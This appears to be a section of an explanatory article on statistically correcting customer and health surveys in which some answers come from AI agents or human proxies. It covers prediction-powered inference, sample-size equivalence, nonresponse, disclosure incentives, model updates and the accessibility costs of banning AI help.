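Once a company knows which answers came from AI, it can still use them. It asks a random sample of the same people for their own answers, measures the average gap, and corrects the full set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the formula for an average:

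corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (Y − f)

The first part is the average of all N AI answers (f). The second is the average difference between people's own answers (Y) and the AI answers for the n people in the sample.

Suppose agents give 10,000 ratings that average 7.9 out of 10. The company picks 400 of the users at random and collects their own ratings, which average 7.3. The agents' ratings for those 400 users average 8.0, which is 0.7 higher than their own, so the company subtracts 0.7 from 7.9 to get a corrected average of 7.2.

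The result is slightly lower than the 7.3 from the sample alone because the formula adjusts for who was sampled. The agents rated the sampled users' experiences a little higher than everyone else's (8.0 against 7.9), which suggests that the sample contained slightly happier people. The formula also works however biased the agents are. If they all added another two points, the first part would rise by two and the second would fall by two, leaving the result unchanged.

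The same method works for choices between two responses, and Xia and colleagues' correction for training on AI labels rests on the same idea.

Individual answers can still be wrong even when the corrected average is right. If agents rate one point too high for younger users and one point too low for an equal number of older ones, the average gap is zero, so the formula changes nothing. A company that wants to compare age groups needs a large enough sample of self-reports from each.

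### When the correction saves little

Correcting the bias is worthwhile in itself, but AI answers save money only if they reduce the number of people the company has to ask. How much they help depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the AI answers account for. With a very large number of suitably scaled AI answers, a sample of n people becomes as informative as one of

n / (1 − R²)

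If agents' answers predict people's answers with an R² of 0.10, surveying 400 people and using the agents gives about as much information as surveying 444 people without them. The digital twins in Peng's mega-study had an average correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, which gives an R² of 0.04 and raises the equivalent sample from 400 to only about 417. A company could get the same gain by surveying 17 more people instead of using the agents.

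When the correlation is weak, the simple formula can make the estimate less precise. If the AI answers vary as much as people's own answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the gap is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of people's own answers. The corrected average is therefore less precise than the sample alone when ρ is below 0.5. Shrinking the AI answers towards their average before applying the formula fixes this. In this case, that means multiplying each answer's distance from the average by ρ. The table shows how many self-reports would be as informative as 400 self-reports combined with a very large number of AI answers.

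| Correlation between AI and people | Simple correction | With shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 667 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 2,105 |

Wei and Zhu tested how much researchers gain in practice, using 83 questions from two large American surveys on attitudes and health. They predicted answers from the background characteristics that census data contain. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers made estimates of averages as precise as those from a sample about 7% to 12% larger. Language models helped a little, but less than the conventional models. Gains were generally larger for health questions than for opinion questions, and smaller for relationships between variables than for averages.

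An agent with a detailed log might do better than one with only census data, which contain nothing about a person's experience of a product. The log would probably help most with questions about events and least with the opinions that preference data should record.

The sample also has to remain random after some users fail to reply. People who let agents fill in their feedback may be the least willing to answer a follow-up. Suppose the company asks 1,000 users and only 300 reply. If the agents rate 0.3 points too high for those who reply and 0.8 points too high for those who don't, they rate 0.65 points too high on average, but the company will subtract only 0.3. Paying people to reply could help, and so could comparing those who answered at once with those who needed reminders.

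### Can anyone rely on disclosure?

A self-reported record depends on people's honesty. Medicare's adjustment also relies on respondents to report whether they had help, but relatives who help have little reason to hide it, whereas paid raters who admit to using a chatbot may lose their pay. In Veselovsky's experiment, most of the workers with the clearest signs of AI use didn't admit it.

Declaring AI answers helps even if only some people do it. If AI supplies 10% of the answers and raises them by half a standard deviation, the overall average rises by 0.05 standard deviations. If people declare 60% of the AI answers and the company corrects those, the undeclared ones, which are 4% of all answers, raise the average by only 0.02 standard deviations. This assumes that declared and hidden AI answers have the same bias, and that the people in the sample answer for themselves.

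Workers who would lose all their pay by declaring AI use will not declare it. A vendor can encourage honesty by paying them anyway and sending the comparison to someone else. It would then pay twice for some comparisons, and some workers would take advantage, so it would need to limit how often each worker could be paid for declared AI use.

Surveys also need a rule for blank answers. When a Medicare member leaves a question about help completing the survey blank, CMS fills in the average for that member's plan. This is reasonable if people skip the question by accident, but not if AI users skip it on purpose.

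### When the model changes

A correction estimated for one model may be wrong for the next. Suppose an agent rates a service 0.6 points too high, and the company subtracts 0.6 from its average. An update reduces the bias to 0.2, but the company keeps subtracting 0.6. The corrected average is now 0.4 points too low, so satisfaction seems to have fallen on the day of the update.

Wei and Zhu note that language models' survey answers can change over time and with the wording of the prompt. The bias from human proxies can also differ between groups. In the Medicare figures, ratings of drug coverage were 0.05 points lower when a proxy answered for someone with a combined plan, but 0.41 points higher when a proxy answered for someone with a separate drug plan. The two groups may differ in ways the adjustment misses, but applying one group's correction to the other would have moved the ratings in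 the wrong direction.

CMS re-estimates its hospital coefficients from each quarter's national data to account for changes over time. A company could likewise collect a new sample of self-reports whenever its agent changes. If the gap between people's ratings and the agent's has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, 400 self-reports are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.18 points and to detect a change of 0.4. But collecting that many is a lot of surveying if the supplier updates its model every month.

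Correcting agents' answers is harder for websites that receive them from many companies' agents. These websites can estimate one correction for all the agents, but it is valid only while the mix of agents stays the same. Estimating a separate correction for each of ten agents takes roughly ten times as many self-reports.

### Whom a ban would exclude

Banning AI answers would exclude some people who can give an opinion only with help, although it would be simpler than recording and correcting those answers. People with aphasia, poor eyesight or little English may need such help. Caiels and colleagues point out that surveys systematically exclude people who can't report for themselves, and that proxies are one way to include them.

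Excluding people can also make the average less accurate. Suppose 10% of customers need AI help to answer, and their true ratings are one point lower than everyone else's. A ban that keeps them out makes the average 0.1 points too high. If the company lets them use AI, and the AI raises their ratings by 0.3 points, the average is 0.03 points too high. The ban causes the larger error whenever these customers' true ratings differ from everyone else's by more than the AI changes their ratings.

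However, an agent can also silence the person it is supposed to help. Caiels and colleagues warn that using a proxy for somebody who could answer an easier version of the form denies that person a voice. Many of the paid carers they interviewed were uncomfortable answering for someone else, and one would refuse to do it for a person who couldn't contribute anything.

FACIT, a family of health questionnaires that Lapin and colleagues include in their review, has a sensible order of preference for how people answer: alone, with help from a neutral person, with help from someone they know, and only as a last resort through a proxy. AI could often provide the neutral help by reading a question aloud, translating it or simplifying its wording, and leaving the person to choose the rating.
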